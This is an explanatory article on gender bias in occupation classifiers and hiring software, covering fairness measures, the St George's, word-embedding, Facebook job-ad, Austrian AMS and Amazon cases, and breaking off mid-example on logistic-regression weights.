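# Gender bias in occupation classifiers and hiring algorithms: the Amazon case, Bias in Bios and what followed

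## How software sorts people into jobs and how gender bias is measured

Employers and recruiters use software to find candidates, sort them by occupation and rank their applications, and some of this software has treated men and women differently. The best-known case is a set of experimental recruiting models at Amazon that marked down résumés containing the word "women's" (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). The best-known study, *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), trained programs to recognise people's occupations from online biographies and found that the programs tended to miss women in occupations with few women and men in occupations with few men.

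An occupation classifier predicts a person's occupation from text or other data about them. A screening system scores, ranks or filters job applicants before or alongside a human decision. Many screening systems contain a classifier.

### How a classifier learns from text

A classifier is a program that assigns items to categories. Its developers supply training data instead of writing the rules themselves. Training data is a collection of past examples, each with a label, which is the answer the developers want the classifier to give. An example might be a biography labeled "surgeon" for an occupation classifier, or an old résumé labeled "hired" for a screening system.

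The program needs numbers, so the developers first turn each text into features. The simplest method takes a long list of words and records a 1 for each word that occurs in the text and a 0 for each word that does not. Word order disappears, which is why researchers call this a bag of words. Each feature then gets a weight, a number that pushes the prediction up or down when the word is present. In logistic regression, a standard method that De-Arteaga and colleagues also used, the calculation is:

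score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here each x is a feature (1 or 0), each w is its weight, and b is a constant. Training means finding the weights. A fitting procedure computes the probabilities for all the training examples, compares them with the labels, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats until the error stops falling. To cover many occupations, developers can fit one model for each and choose the occupation whose model gives the highest probability.

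An example with invented weights shows how gender can affect the score. Suppose the model for "surgeon" has a constant of −1.5 and gives "surgery" a weight of +2.0, "patients" +0.5, "she" −0.8 and "he" zero. A biography with "surgery", "patients" and "he" scores 1.0, which is a probability of 73%. Changing "he" to "she" lowers the score to 0.2 and the probability to 55%. If the model for "physician" returns 60% for both versions, the classifier labels the man a surgeon and the woman a physician, although their biographies are otherwise identical.

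A classifier can learn to use gender without anyone writing a rule about it. If few surgeons in the training data are women, "she" is rarer in the biographies labelled "surgeon" than in the others. Giving the word a negative weight then reproduces the labels slightly better, unless the other words already carry the same information. More elaborate models replace the ones and zeros with embeddings (lists of numbers that place words of similar use close together) and the single weighted sum with many layers of sums. This makes it harder to tell what any one word contributes, but training still gives more influence to whatever helps reproduce the labels.

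### Predicting an occupation, scoring an applicant, deciding whom to hire

Whether someone is a surgeon can be checked. Recruiters often want to know this, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that recruiters browse candidates' websites to find out. When a classifier does this instead and labels a surgeon as a physician, a recruiter who searches for surgeons won't find that person.

Scoring an applicant is a different task because there is no settled answer to who is a good candidate. Developers have to choose a recorded substitute, such as past hiring decisions or performance ratings.

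The decision to hire comes later still and usually involves a person. In 2018, Dastin described a Goldman Sachs tool that matched applicants with the division that would suit them best, which is close to classification, and a LinkedIn product that ranked candidates for each job posting. John Jersin, a LinkedIn vice president, said at the time that he would not trust any AI system to make a hiring decision on its own. The effect of a biased score therefore depends on how people use it. A recruiter may ignore the score, but if they read only the first ten names on a list of several hundred, a tiny difference in score can determine whether a candidate gets an interview.

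### Where gender can enter

The first possible source of bias is the make-up of the training data. If most of the past examples come from men, the model has few examples from which to learn how to weigh words that appear mainly on women's résumés. A feature can also predict success well for men but poorly for women, and a model fitted mostly to men will rely on it for everyone.

Labels are a separate source of bias. If managers preferred men over equally good women, the label "hired" reflects that preference, and the more accurately a model predicts the label, the more closely it reproduces the preference. The choice of target, the quantity developers train the model to predict, can introduce bias even when every label is correct. For example, a model that predicts who will work two years without a break will give lower scores to people likely to take parental leave, however well they do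 the job.

Proxies are features that carry information about gender without naming it, such as a women's college on a résumé. They limit what developers can achieve by scrubbing, which means deleting first names, pronouns and titles from a text before the model processes it. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to the curtain that orchestras hang in front of musicians at auditions. The jury can still hear the candidates' shoes, which may reveal their gender, so orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask the players to take their shoes off. Similarly, a scrubbed biography still contains many proxies for gender.

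Lastly, the way people use the output matters, including where they set the pass mark. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law against job discrimination. In its guidelines on selection procedures, the EEOC (1978) warned that evidence good enough to justify using a test as a pass/fail screen may be too weak to justify ranking people by their scores.

These sources of bias need different remedies. Adding more women's résumés to the training data does not correct labels that record a preference for men, and deleting pronouns does not fix a badly chosen target.

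### Four measures

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that a procedure selects. If 100 women apply and the procedure selects 30, their selection rate is 30%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If men have the highest rate, at 50%, the women's impact ratio is 0.6.

US practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. This "four-fifths rule" comes from the same guidelines and is not a strict cutoff. Under the EEOC's text, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. The agencies look first at the whole selection process and usually do not examine its parts if the overall result shows no adverse impact. A software screen with lopsided results can therefore go unexamined if later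 stages even out the totals.

The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) projects that the final action will come in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. Selection rates will remain in use regardless, because researchers rely on them and New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) requires bias audits of hiring tools to calculate them by sex and by race or ethnicity.

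Neither number takes any account of who was suitable. The true positive rate (TPR) does. For an occupation classifier, it is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly recognises as belonging to it. De-Arteaga and colleagues define it for gender g and occupation y as a conditional probability, where Y is the true occupation, Ŷ the predicted one and G the person's gender:

TPR(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y)

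The TPR gender gap is the difference between the two genders:

TPR gender gap(y) = TPR(women, y) − TPR(men, y)

A negative gap means the classifier misses women in that occupation more often than men. A screening system labels people "suitable" instead of assigning an occupation, so the gap is the share of suitable women who pass minus the share of suitable men who pass.

The name-swap test checks a single application by submitting the same résumé under a man's and a woman's name and comparing the decisions. The method is older than the software. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered help-wanted advertisements with fictitious résumés, varied only the names, and counted the invitations to interview. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping the pronouns in biographies. They note that a swap shows what a classifier would predict if the same text carried the other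 gender's markers, but not what it would predict if the person had been of the other gender, because that person might have had a different career and described it in different words.

### How the measures can disagree

Take an invented screen with 80 male and 20 female applicants, half of each group suitable for the job.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 80 | 20 |
| Suitable applicants | 40 | 10 |
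| Suitable applicants who pass | 32 | 6 |
| Unsuitable applicants who pass | 8 | 4 |
| Selection rate | 40/80 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 32/40 = 80% | 6/10 = 60% |

Both selection rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But the TPR gap is minus 20 points, so a suitable woman is less likely to pass than a suitable man. The selection rates are still equal because the screen also passes unsuitable women at twice the rate of unsuitable men (40% against 20%). The employer who interviews those who passed will find 80% of the men suitable and only 60% of the women, and may conclude that women are the weaker candidates, although the two groups were equally good when they applied. Such measurements are also fragile when they cover few people. Here, the TPR gap would have been zero if two more of the suitable women had passed.

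The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose only 5 of the 20 women are suitable and the screen makes no mistakes. It passes 40 men and 5 women. The TPR gap is zero, but the selection rates are 50% for men and 25% for women, so the impact ratio is 0.5, far below the warning line.

Computer scientists have argued over which of these results should count as fair. The flawless screen fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt et al., 2016) proposed two other standards. "Equalized odds" requires that men and women have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates (the share of unsuitable people who pass). The weaker "equal opportunity" requires only equal true positive rates, and the TPR gender gap measures departures from it. One attraction of equalized odds, as Hardt and colleagues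 point out, is that a perfectly accurate predictor, such as the flawless screen, always satisfies it.

That argument holds only if the labels are correct. If 10 of the 20 women were actually suitable but the managers who labelled them recognised only 5, the "flawless" screen would reject half the suitable women and none of the suitable men. The true gap would be minus 50 points, but the gap calculated from the managers' labels would be zero. The impact ratio doesn't depend on labels, and its value of 0.5 would have been a warning sign. Wrong labels are a serious concern for suitability but a minor one for occupations, since a surgeon's occupation is seldom in dispute.

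A name-swap test might not detect bias in any of these screens. If the names have no effect and the whole difference comes from proxies elsewhere in the résumé, both résumés in each swapped pair will get the same decision.

### Harm, unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

Researchers use the term allocation harm for cases where a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as an interview, from members of a group. They distinguish it from the harm of a demeaning or stereotyped portrayal, which can occur without anyone losing an opportunity. A wrong prediction does not by itself deprive anyone of a job. De-Arteaga and colleagues accurately describe allocation harms as "potential", since they built their classifiers for research and recruited no one with them.

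US lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination, which the measures above pick up differently. Disparate treatment means treating individuals differently because of their gender, as when a résumé fails under a woman's name but passes under a man's. The name-swap test checks for this. Disparate impact means applying the same procedure to everyone but getting unequal outcomes, as happens with a height requirement. Selection rates are the usual starting point for showing it.

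Unequal outcomes are not automatically unlawful. According to National Law Review, once a plaintiff shows that a particular procedure causes them, the employer must prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, asks one question of any screening device, old or new: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" This part of the law is set by statute, so it would remain in force if the guidelines were withdrawn.

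Fixing one of the two wrongs can cause the other. The employer in the first invented example could close the TPR gap by lowering the pass mark for women only, which would deliberately treat individuals differently. Another two suitable women would pass. If even one additional unsuitable woman passed with them, the women's selection rate would rise to 65%, and the men, still at 50%, would have an impact ratio of 0.77.

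## Early cases: medical school admissions, word statistics, job adverts and an employment office

By the end of 2018, when Amazon's recruiting models became public knowledge, several other systems that sorted people for study or work had already treated men and women differently, for various reasons. A London medical school wrote its selectors' habits into a program. Researchers found occupational stereotypes in word statistics computed from ordinary news and web text. Facebook delivered job adverts unevenly, in at least one case because adverts cost more to show to women. Austria's employment service calculated from its own records that women were less likely to find work and put that difference into a score.

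### St George's: a program that copied its selectors

At St George's Hospital Medical School, staff used to read each application form and decide whom to interview. Geoffrey Franglen, a vice-dean and one of the assessors, found the work slow and the assessors inconsistent. In *Untold History of AI*, Oscar Schwartz (2019) recounts how Franglen studied how the assessors made their decisions and wrote a program to do the same.

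Lowry and Macpherson (1988) described the rest of the case in a *British Medical Journal* editorial, *A blot on the profession*. Franglen modified the program until, by 1979, its results correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings (at 100%, the two sets of scores would rise and fall in perfect step). From 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

Applicants did not state their race on the form, so the program used their names and places of birth to sort them into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". According to Schwartz, an applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. Lowry and Macpherson reported that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year (3%) may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Their estimate does not include a separate figure for women.

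In December 1986, two doctors on the school's staff alerted the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. In 1988 the Commission found that the school had discriminated by race and sex. The program explicitly treated women unequally by deducting points from applicants for being female.

The bias came from the labels. Franglen wanted the program to reproduce the panel's gradings, and the panel had been marking down women and applicants with foreign names. Lowry and Macpherson likewise wrote that the program introduced no new bias and reflected what was already in the system. The high correlation measured only how closely the program matched the panel's gradings.

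The program also left better evidence than the panel had, because its deductions were written down and applied to everyone, while a human selector who prefers men can give a different reason for each rejection. St George's admitted a larger share of students from ethnic minorities than most other London medical schools, where people did the selecting. Differences in who applied could explain some of that, but the comparison gives no reason to think St George's would have been fairer if it had never used a computer.

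### Word embeddings: stereotypes in ordinary text

Franglen worked from a record of decisions about applicants. In 2016 and 2017, two groups of researchers found gender associations in text that did not record decisions about people.

They studied word embeddings. Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced the best-known method of making them, word2vec, in 2013. It gives every word a vector, a list of numbers that starts out random. A training procedure then goes through a large body of text, predicts each word from its neighbours (or the neighbours from the word), and adjusts the vectors a little after each error. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. For example, the vectors for "nurse" and "doctor" end up close together because both words occur near "patient" and "hospital".

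The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman" or "son" from "daughter". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues took ten such pairs and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the single direction that the differences had most in common. The cosine between this gender direction and an occupation word's vector measures how far the word leans towards women or men.

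In a made-up embedding with two numbers per word, "she" could be (0.8, 0.6) and "he" (−0.8, 0.6). Their difference is (1.6, 0), so the gender direction lies along the first axis. If "nurse" is (0.3, 0.95) and "surgeon" is (−0.2, 0.98), both of length about 1, their cosines with the gender direction are about +0.3 and −0.2, so "nurse" is closer to "she" and "surgeon" is closer to "he". The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have several hundred numbers per word.

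In an embedding trained on Google News articles, the occupations closest to "she" included homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian, while those closest to "he" included maestro, skipper, philosopher and captain. The researchers also generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y" and asked ten crowd workers to rate each one. At least five raters judged 72 of the analogies appropriate, and at least five judged 29 stereotyped. All ten found bias in the pair midwife and doctor, nine in nurse and surgeon, and eight in interior designer and architect.

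The analogies that made the paper famous are the weaker part of its evidence. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual analogy programs cannot return a word from the question. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to ...", such a program must return a word other than "doctor", even when "doctor" is the nearest answer. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead searched for pairs of words whose difference ran parallel to "she" minus "he". This procedure also can only produce two different words, because a word minus itself has no direction. An analogy such as nurse and surgeon therefore shows that the two words differ along the gender direction, but not that "nurse" is the embedding's best match for a woman surgeon.

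Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) avoided analogies in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They compared each occupation word w with a set A of female words and a set B of male words:

association(w) = [mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)] / standard deviation of cos(w, x)

The first mean covers the words in A, the second covers those in B, and the standard deviation covers both sets together. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all the occupations on a common scale. The researchers calculated this score for 50 occupations, using an embedding trained on 840 billion words and symbols of web text. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in official US statistics for 2015.

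The correlation is striking because the training procedure had no access to employment figures. Part of the explanation is that most nurses, for example, are women, so people who write about a particular nurse usually write "she". The link was weaker in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg et al., 2018), which made a similar comparison with the Google News embedding and a different list of occupations. In that study, women's share of an occupation accounted for about half of the variation in its gender association, whereas a correlation of 0.90 corresponds to about four fifths. The strength of the link therefore depends on the text, the embedding and the choice of occupations.

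Word vectors that perfectly matched employment statistics could still do harm when a program applied them to individuals. In a hypothetical example from Bolukbasi and colleagues, a search engine ranks computer science students' web pages by how close their words are to the query, and two pages differ only in the student's first name. If the vectors for male names lie closer to "computer programmer" because most programmers are men, the man's page ranks above the woman's.

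None of these studies screened applicants, so they showed how bias could reach a hiring system but documented no case in which it had. Word2vec and similar methods give each word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence. From 2018 onwards, developers replaced these static embeddings with language models that compute each word's vector from its context, so the numbers above do not carry over to those models. Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a way of subtracting the gender direction from occupation words, the first of many removal methods that researchers later tried on occupation classifiers.

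### Job adverts: who gets to see the vacancy

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), Datta, Tschantz and Datta, of Carnegie Mellon University and the International Computer Science Institute, tested whether the gender in Google's advertising settings affected which job adverts people saw. Their program, AdFisher, ran 1,000 simulated browsers and randomly set the gender to female for some and male for the others. All the browsers then visited the same employment websites, after which AdFisher recorded the adverts they received on a news site. Google showed a career-coaching firm's adverts for jobs paying over $200,000 to the browsers set to male 1,852 times and to those set to female 318 times.

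Because the browsers differed only in the gender setting, that setting must have caused the gap. But the experiment could not identify who was responsible. The coaching firm might have asked Google for male viewers. Google's software might have learned that men clicked on the advert more often. Or other advertisers might have paid more to reach women, leaving fewer slots for this advert.

Lambrecht and Tucker found evidence for the last explanation in another campaign. *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019) describes a Facebook advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) that they ran in 191 countries and set to reach men and women alike. Over 20% more men than women saw it.

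Lambrecht and Tucker traced the gap to price. Platforms sell advertising space by auction, and young women are more expensive to reach because many companies compete for their attention. A system that seeks the most clicks for a given budget will then buy more of the cheaper audience. Lack of interest among women does not explain the gap, because women who saw the advert were more likely than men to click on it. The gap also did not follow differences between countries in women's position in the labour market, as it might have if the software had absorbed local prejudice.

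In an example with invented prices, showing an advert 1,000 times costs $8 for men, who click 10 times, and $10 for women, who click 11 times. A dollar therefore buys 1.25 clicks from men and 1.1 from women, so the system favours men even though women are more likely to click. This can happen even if no training example is wrong or prejudiced, so cleaner data would not prevent it. The bias comes from what the system is told to maximise and from what other advertisers, such as sellers of consumer goods, are willing to pay.

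For *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought Facebook adverts for different jobs with the same target audience and budget. The audience reached was 90% male for lumber industry jobs and 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs. Competition for women's attention was the same for both, so price alone cannot explain the difference, and the content of the adverts must also have mattered.

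The researchers then made some images almost completely transparent, so that they looked blank to people but a program could still read them. Facebook still delivered images of stereotypically male subjects mostly to men and images of stereotypically female subjects mostly to women. Viewers could not have been reacting to images they could not see, so Facebook's software must have been analysing the images and predicting who would be interested. Ali and colleagues also confirmed that adverts with smaller daily budgets reached a smaller proportion of women.

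*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) controlled for the possibility that fewer women are qualified for some jobs, such as lumber work. It paired adverts for jobs with similar requirements at companies with different proportions of women in their workforces. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, for example, but nearly all of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. If only qualifications affected delivery, the two adverts' audiences should have had about the same proportion of women, but on Facebook the Domino's advert reached relatively more men. The researchers found the same kind of difference there for software engineers and sales staff. They found none on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can deliver job adverts without it.

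### The rulings on Meta in the Netherlands and France

By then Meta, which owns Facebook, had restricted what advertisers could request. Its spokesperson told the press, "We do not allow advertisers to target these ads based on gender." The rule does not affect the second stage, in which Facebook's software chooses who sees the advert from the audience the advertiser has permitted. The British campaign group Global Witness set out to test that stage.

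Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them neutral pictures and wording, paid Facebook to run them and looked at the audiences after about a week. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, described this method in Anadolu Ajansı's interview *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, in tests in several countries in 2022 and 2023, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs stereotypically held by men, such as mechanic, and women 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher.

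Global Witness had first complained to two British regulators. Facebook replied, in a response Global Witness published, that its system is meant to show people the adverts that will interest them most. Complaints to the Dutch and French authorities followed. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* mentions a parallel case in the United States, in which the group Real Women in Trucking complained to the EEOC that Facebook's delivery of job adverts discriminated by age and gender.

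On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in its Opinion 2025-17 that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook in Europe, had discriminated indirectly by gender when showing job adverts to Dutch users. Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact. The Institute did not need to examine the software's code. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Showing job adverts counts as a service under Dutch equal treatment law. Global Witness's figures were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut and did not.

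The Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its advertising algorithm for stereotyping and counter it. This duty may matter more than the percentages, because a company cannot meet it by saying that it never intended the result. According to MediaLaws, the algorithm learns from what users click on, and Meta acknowledged that gender can be among the algorithm's data and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. Clicks serve as training labels, so if men have clicked on mechanics' jobs more often in the past, the system shows such jobs to men, and women get fewer chances to click on them and change the pattern.

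Anadolu Ajansı reports that the Institute found no age discrimination, although Bannor's side had also presented figures on age. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

The French Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights), an independent public authority, reached a similar conclusion in decision 2025-182 of 10 October 2025. Its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) summarises the decision without naming the platform, which press reports identify as Meta. Associations had tested the platform with adverts for several jobs. Women made up 94% of the audience for a childcare job, and men 85% of the audience for a pilot's job. The authority considered that this disadvantages both sexes, because each misses vacancies in the other's traditional occupations, and that women may lose more if the jobs they do not see are better paid. It recommended that the platform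 ensure within three months that it delivers job adverts without discrimination.

These percentages can be roughly converted to selection rates. If equal numbers of men and women could have received the pilot's advert, a woman was 15/85, or 0.18, times as likely to see it as a man. On the same assumption, a man was 6/94, or 0.06, times as likely to see the childcare advert as a woman. Both ratios are far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. An uneven mix of men and women on Facebook could shift them somewhat but could hardly produce gaps this large, especially in opposite directions. The tests do not separate the effects of price and predicted interest, and a few adverts cannot show how large the skew is across all the vacancies on the platform.

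The Dutch Institute's opinions are not binding, and the Défenseur des droits says its own decisions aren't either. If a company ignores a recommendation, the French authority can order it to act by a deadline and, if it still doesn't comply, publish a special report naming it. Meta rejected the French decision in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

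### Austria's employment service: a published deduction for women

Outsiders had to infer what Facebook's software was doing from its results. In Austria, anyone could read the formula. In 2018 the public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), presented a statistical model that estimated each unemployed person's chances of finding work. Its developers, Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, published an example in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018). It was a logistic regression, the same weighted sum that a simple occupation classifier uses. It predicted whether a person would have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the following seven months. These are some of its coefficients:

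| Characteristic | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Constant | +0.10 |
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care responsibilities (counted for women only) | −0.15 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 |
| Little employment in recent years | −0.74 |

A man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, only compulsory schooling and none of the listed disadvantages scores 0.10, which the logistic formula converts to a probability of 52.5%. A woman with the same record scores −0.04, or 49.0%. If she has care responsibilities, her score falls to −0.19 and her probability to 45.3%. A father with the same responsibilities stays at 52.5%. AMS said it treated mothers and fathers differently because care responsibilities had no measurable effect on men's chances.

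AMS planned to use the estimates to divide unemployed people into three groups. People with a probability above 66% in this short-term calculation would form the high group. A second calculation estimated the chance of six months' work within two years, and people below 25% would form the low group. Everyone else would be in the middle group. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS wanted to distribute its support more efficiently and give most of it to the middle group, on the view that the high group needed less help and that expensive training would achieve little for the low group. Advisers were to make the final decision in each case.

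Johannes Kopf, the head of AMS, defended the coefficient by saying it reflected employers' greater reluctance to hire women. If the statistics were sound, leaving gender out would have made the model overestimate women's chances without helping any of them find a job. Unlike at St George's, a low estimate did not mean rejection. If the man above had one earlier period of registration with AMS, which the formula counted as +0.65, his probability would be 67.9%, putting him in the high group. A woman with the same record would have a probability of 64.8% and fall into the middle group, where she would get more support than he would.

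The same deduction works against women at the other boundary. If the long-term calculation also lowers a woman's estimate, she can drop from the middle group to the low one and lose access to the more expensive training. The main objection, made by Allhutter and colleagues in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020), was that the system would turn past inequality into a reason for distributing help unequally. A woman with care responsibilities starts with a double deduction. Being over 50 or in poor health adds to it, so the state invests least in the people whom employers treat worst.

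Both sides could accept every coefficient in the table and still disagree about what AMS should do with accurate estimates, so better data would not have settled their dispute. The same figures could have justified giving the low group the most help. Applying a group average to an individual is also a problem. The coefficient of −0.14 summarises how women with similar records fared in the past. It lowers a particular woman's estimate without any information about whether she will meet an employer who prefers men.

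On 19 August 2020, a few months before AMS planned to introduce the system nationwide, the Austrian data protection authority prohibited it. The authority found that AMS had no sufficient legal basis for processing the data and that the system amounted to prohibited automated decision-making. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the litigation that followed. The Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS in December 2020, and the authority appealed to a higher court, which ordered a new examination. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again, holding that the system did not make automated decisions of the kind that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids, because advisers could use other information and override the estimate. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, although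 the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

The judgment therefore rests on the advisers' freedom to disagree with the estimate. It addresses data protection law and does not settle whether a deduction for women is fair or how often busy advisers would have departed from the estimate. No nationwide figures exist, since the system never went into general use. Eurofound describes the decision as supporting the tool's continued use, but AMS had already deleted almost everything because the 2020 prohibition also covered storage of the data. Kopf put the loss at about 2.5 million euros. According to VOL.AT, he said that AMS would not revive the model and that today one would probably use AI instead of the regression.

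## Amazon's recruiting models, 2014 to 2018

Unlike AMS, Amazon has never published the weights in its recruiting models. Almost everything the public knows about them comes from one Reuters article, published in October 2018, in which Dastin cited five people familiar with the project who spoke anonymously.

### What the team built

In 2014 Amazon, which already used software to run its warehouses and set its prices, began trying to automate its search for staff. Its worldwide workforce more than tripled between June 2015 and the publication of Dastin's article, reaching 575,700. A team that grew to about a dozen people, based in Amazon's Edinburgh engineering office, set out to write software that would crawl the web for people worth recruiting. The software gave candidates one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon. One of Dastin's sources said managers wanted to feed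 in 100 résumés: "it will spit out the top five, and we'll hire those."

The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models learned from résumés that people, mostly men, had sent to Amazon over ten years. The fixed list of terms suggests that the models used something close to a bag of words, although Dastin does not name the method.

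By 2015 Amazon had realised that the software did not rate men and women alike for software developer jobs and other technical posts. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants share, such as writing particular programming languages, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

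Dastin attributes the two penalties to several people but the finding about verbs to only one, so the penalties are better supported. Nobody said how large the penalties were or how many of the 500 models applied them. Amazon has not released the code, the training data, any error rates or a count of the people affected. In 2018 it also did not disclose how many of its technical staff were women, so there is no figure to support the statement that most résumés came from men.

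However, the sources gave specific details, and Amazon declined to comment on the technology's problems rather than deny them. It is reasonable to accept that the penalty on the word "women's" existed, but nobody outside the company can say how large it was.

### Whether recruiters used the scores

In its one statement, Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates." Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires, but never relied on the rankings alone.

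Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men*, published the same day, presented the statement as a rebuttal of the sources. Dastin was more careful and noted that Amazon did not elaborate and did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

Both accounts could be true. Recruiters search for people to approach and also assess people who have applied. A recruiter who took names from the tool's list and then judged each person independently would not, in a narrow sense, have used the tool to evaluate anyone. But a woman who received two stars instead of four might have been left off the list and never heard from Amazon.

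Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), explained that such harm is hard to trace because people who never get an interview can rarely identify the practice that kept them out. The Amazon case therefore documents biased scores and a way they could have caused allocation harm, but not anyone who lost a job or an interview because of them.

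### Why the project ended

Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because, the sources said, executives had lost hope for the project. The sources described problems besides gender bias: the data behind the models was faulty, the software often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. Goodman writes that Amazon dropped the project after a year because engineers could not fix the gender problem, but Dastin's account does not support that timing or gender bias as the only cause.

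Results can be almost random and still be biased. A screen might pass 50% of men and 30% of women, with suitable and unsuitable people passing at the same rate within each group. The employer would learn nothing from its decisions about which men or which women can do the job, but the impact ratio would be 0.6 and the TPR gap minus 20 points.

The random results count against a common reading of the case, that the software faithfully copied Amazon's past. If Amazon's models had reproduced the company's hiring decisions as closely as the program at St George's reproduced its selectors' gradings, they would not have kept recommending unqualified people, unless Amazon had regularly hired such people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless uses Amazon as its example of accurate data that records an unjust world, although Dastin's sources complained about the data.

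The number of terms may have contributed to the randomness, although none of the sources mentioned this. Suppose Amazon had a million résumés and divided them evenly among the 500 models. Each model would then have 2,000 examples from which to set 50,000 weights. With so many more weights than examples, a model can match every label by relying on coincidences in the data. For example, if the only applicant who mentioned falconry got a job, the model could give other applicants a higher score for mentioning it. Statisticians call this overfitting. Developers have standard ways to limit it, but it is unknown which, if any, the Edinburgh team used.

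### Does the shortage of women's résumés explain the penalty?

The usual explanation, given in Dastin's article, is that the models learned to prefer men because most of the résumés came from men. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé-screening software, still describes how a model can learn the under-representation of women in past records as an indicator of success. This explanation is incomplete, because a model gives a word a negative weight when the word is rarer among the examples with the desired label than among the others, and a word that is rare in the whole collection can be equally rare in both groups.

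The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a logistic regression with a single feature, the presence or absence of one word. Call the examples with the desired label positive and the rest negative. The odds are the number of positive examples divided by the number of negative ones, and the fitted weight is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio:

weight = ln(odds among résumés with the word / odds among résumés without it)

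Three invented cases show what this means for the word "women's". In each, the word appears on a fifth of the women's résumés and none of the men's.

**(a) Equal hiring rates.** An employer receives applications from 850 men and 150 women and hires 10% of each group. The word appears on 30 résumés. The employer hires 3 of these applicants and rejects 27, so their odds of being hired are 1 to 9. It hires 97 of the other 970 applicants and rejects 873, which gives the same odds. The odds ratio is 1, so the word's weight is ln(1) = 0. The word has no effect on the model's predictions, although 85% of the applications in the training data came from men.

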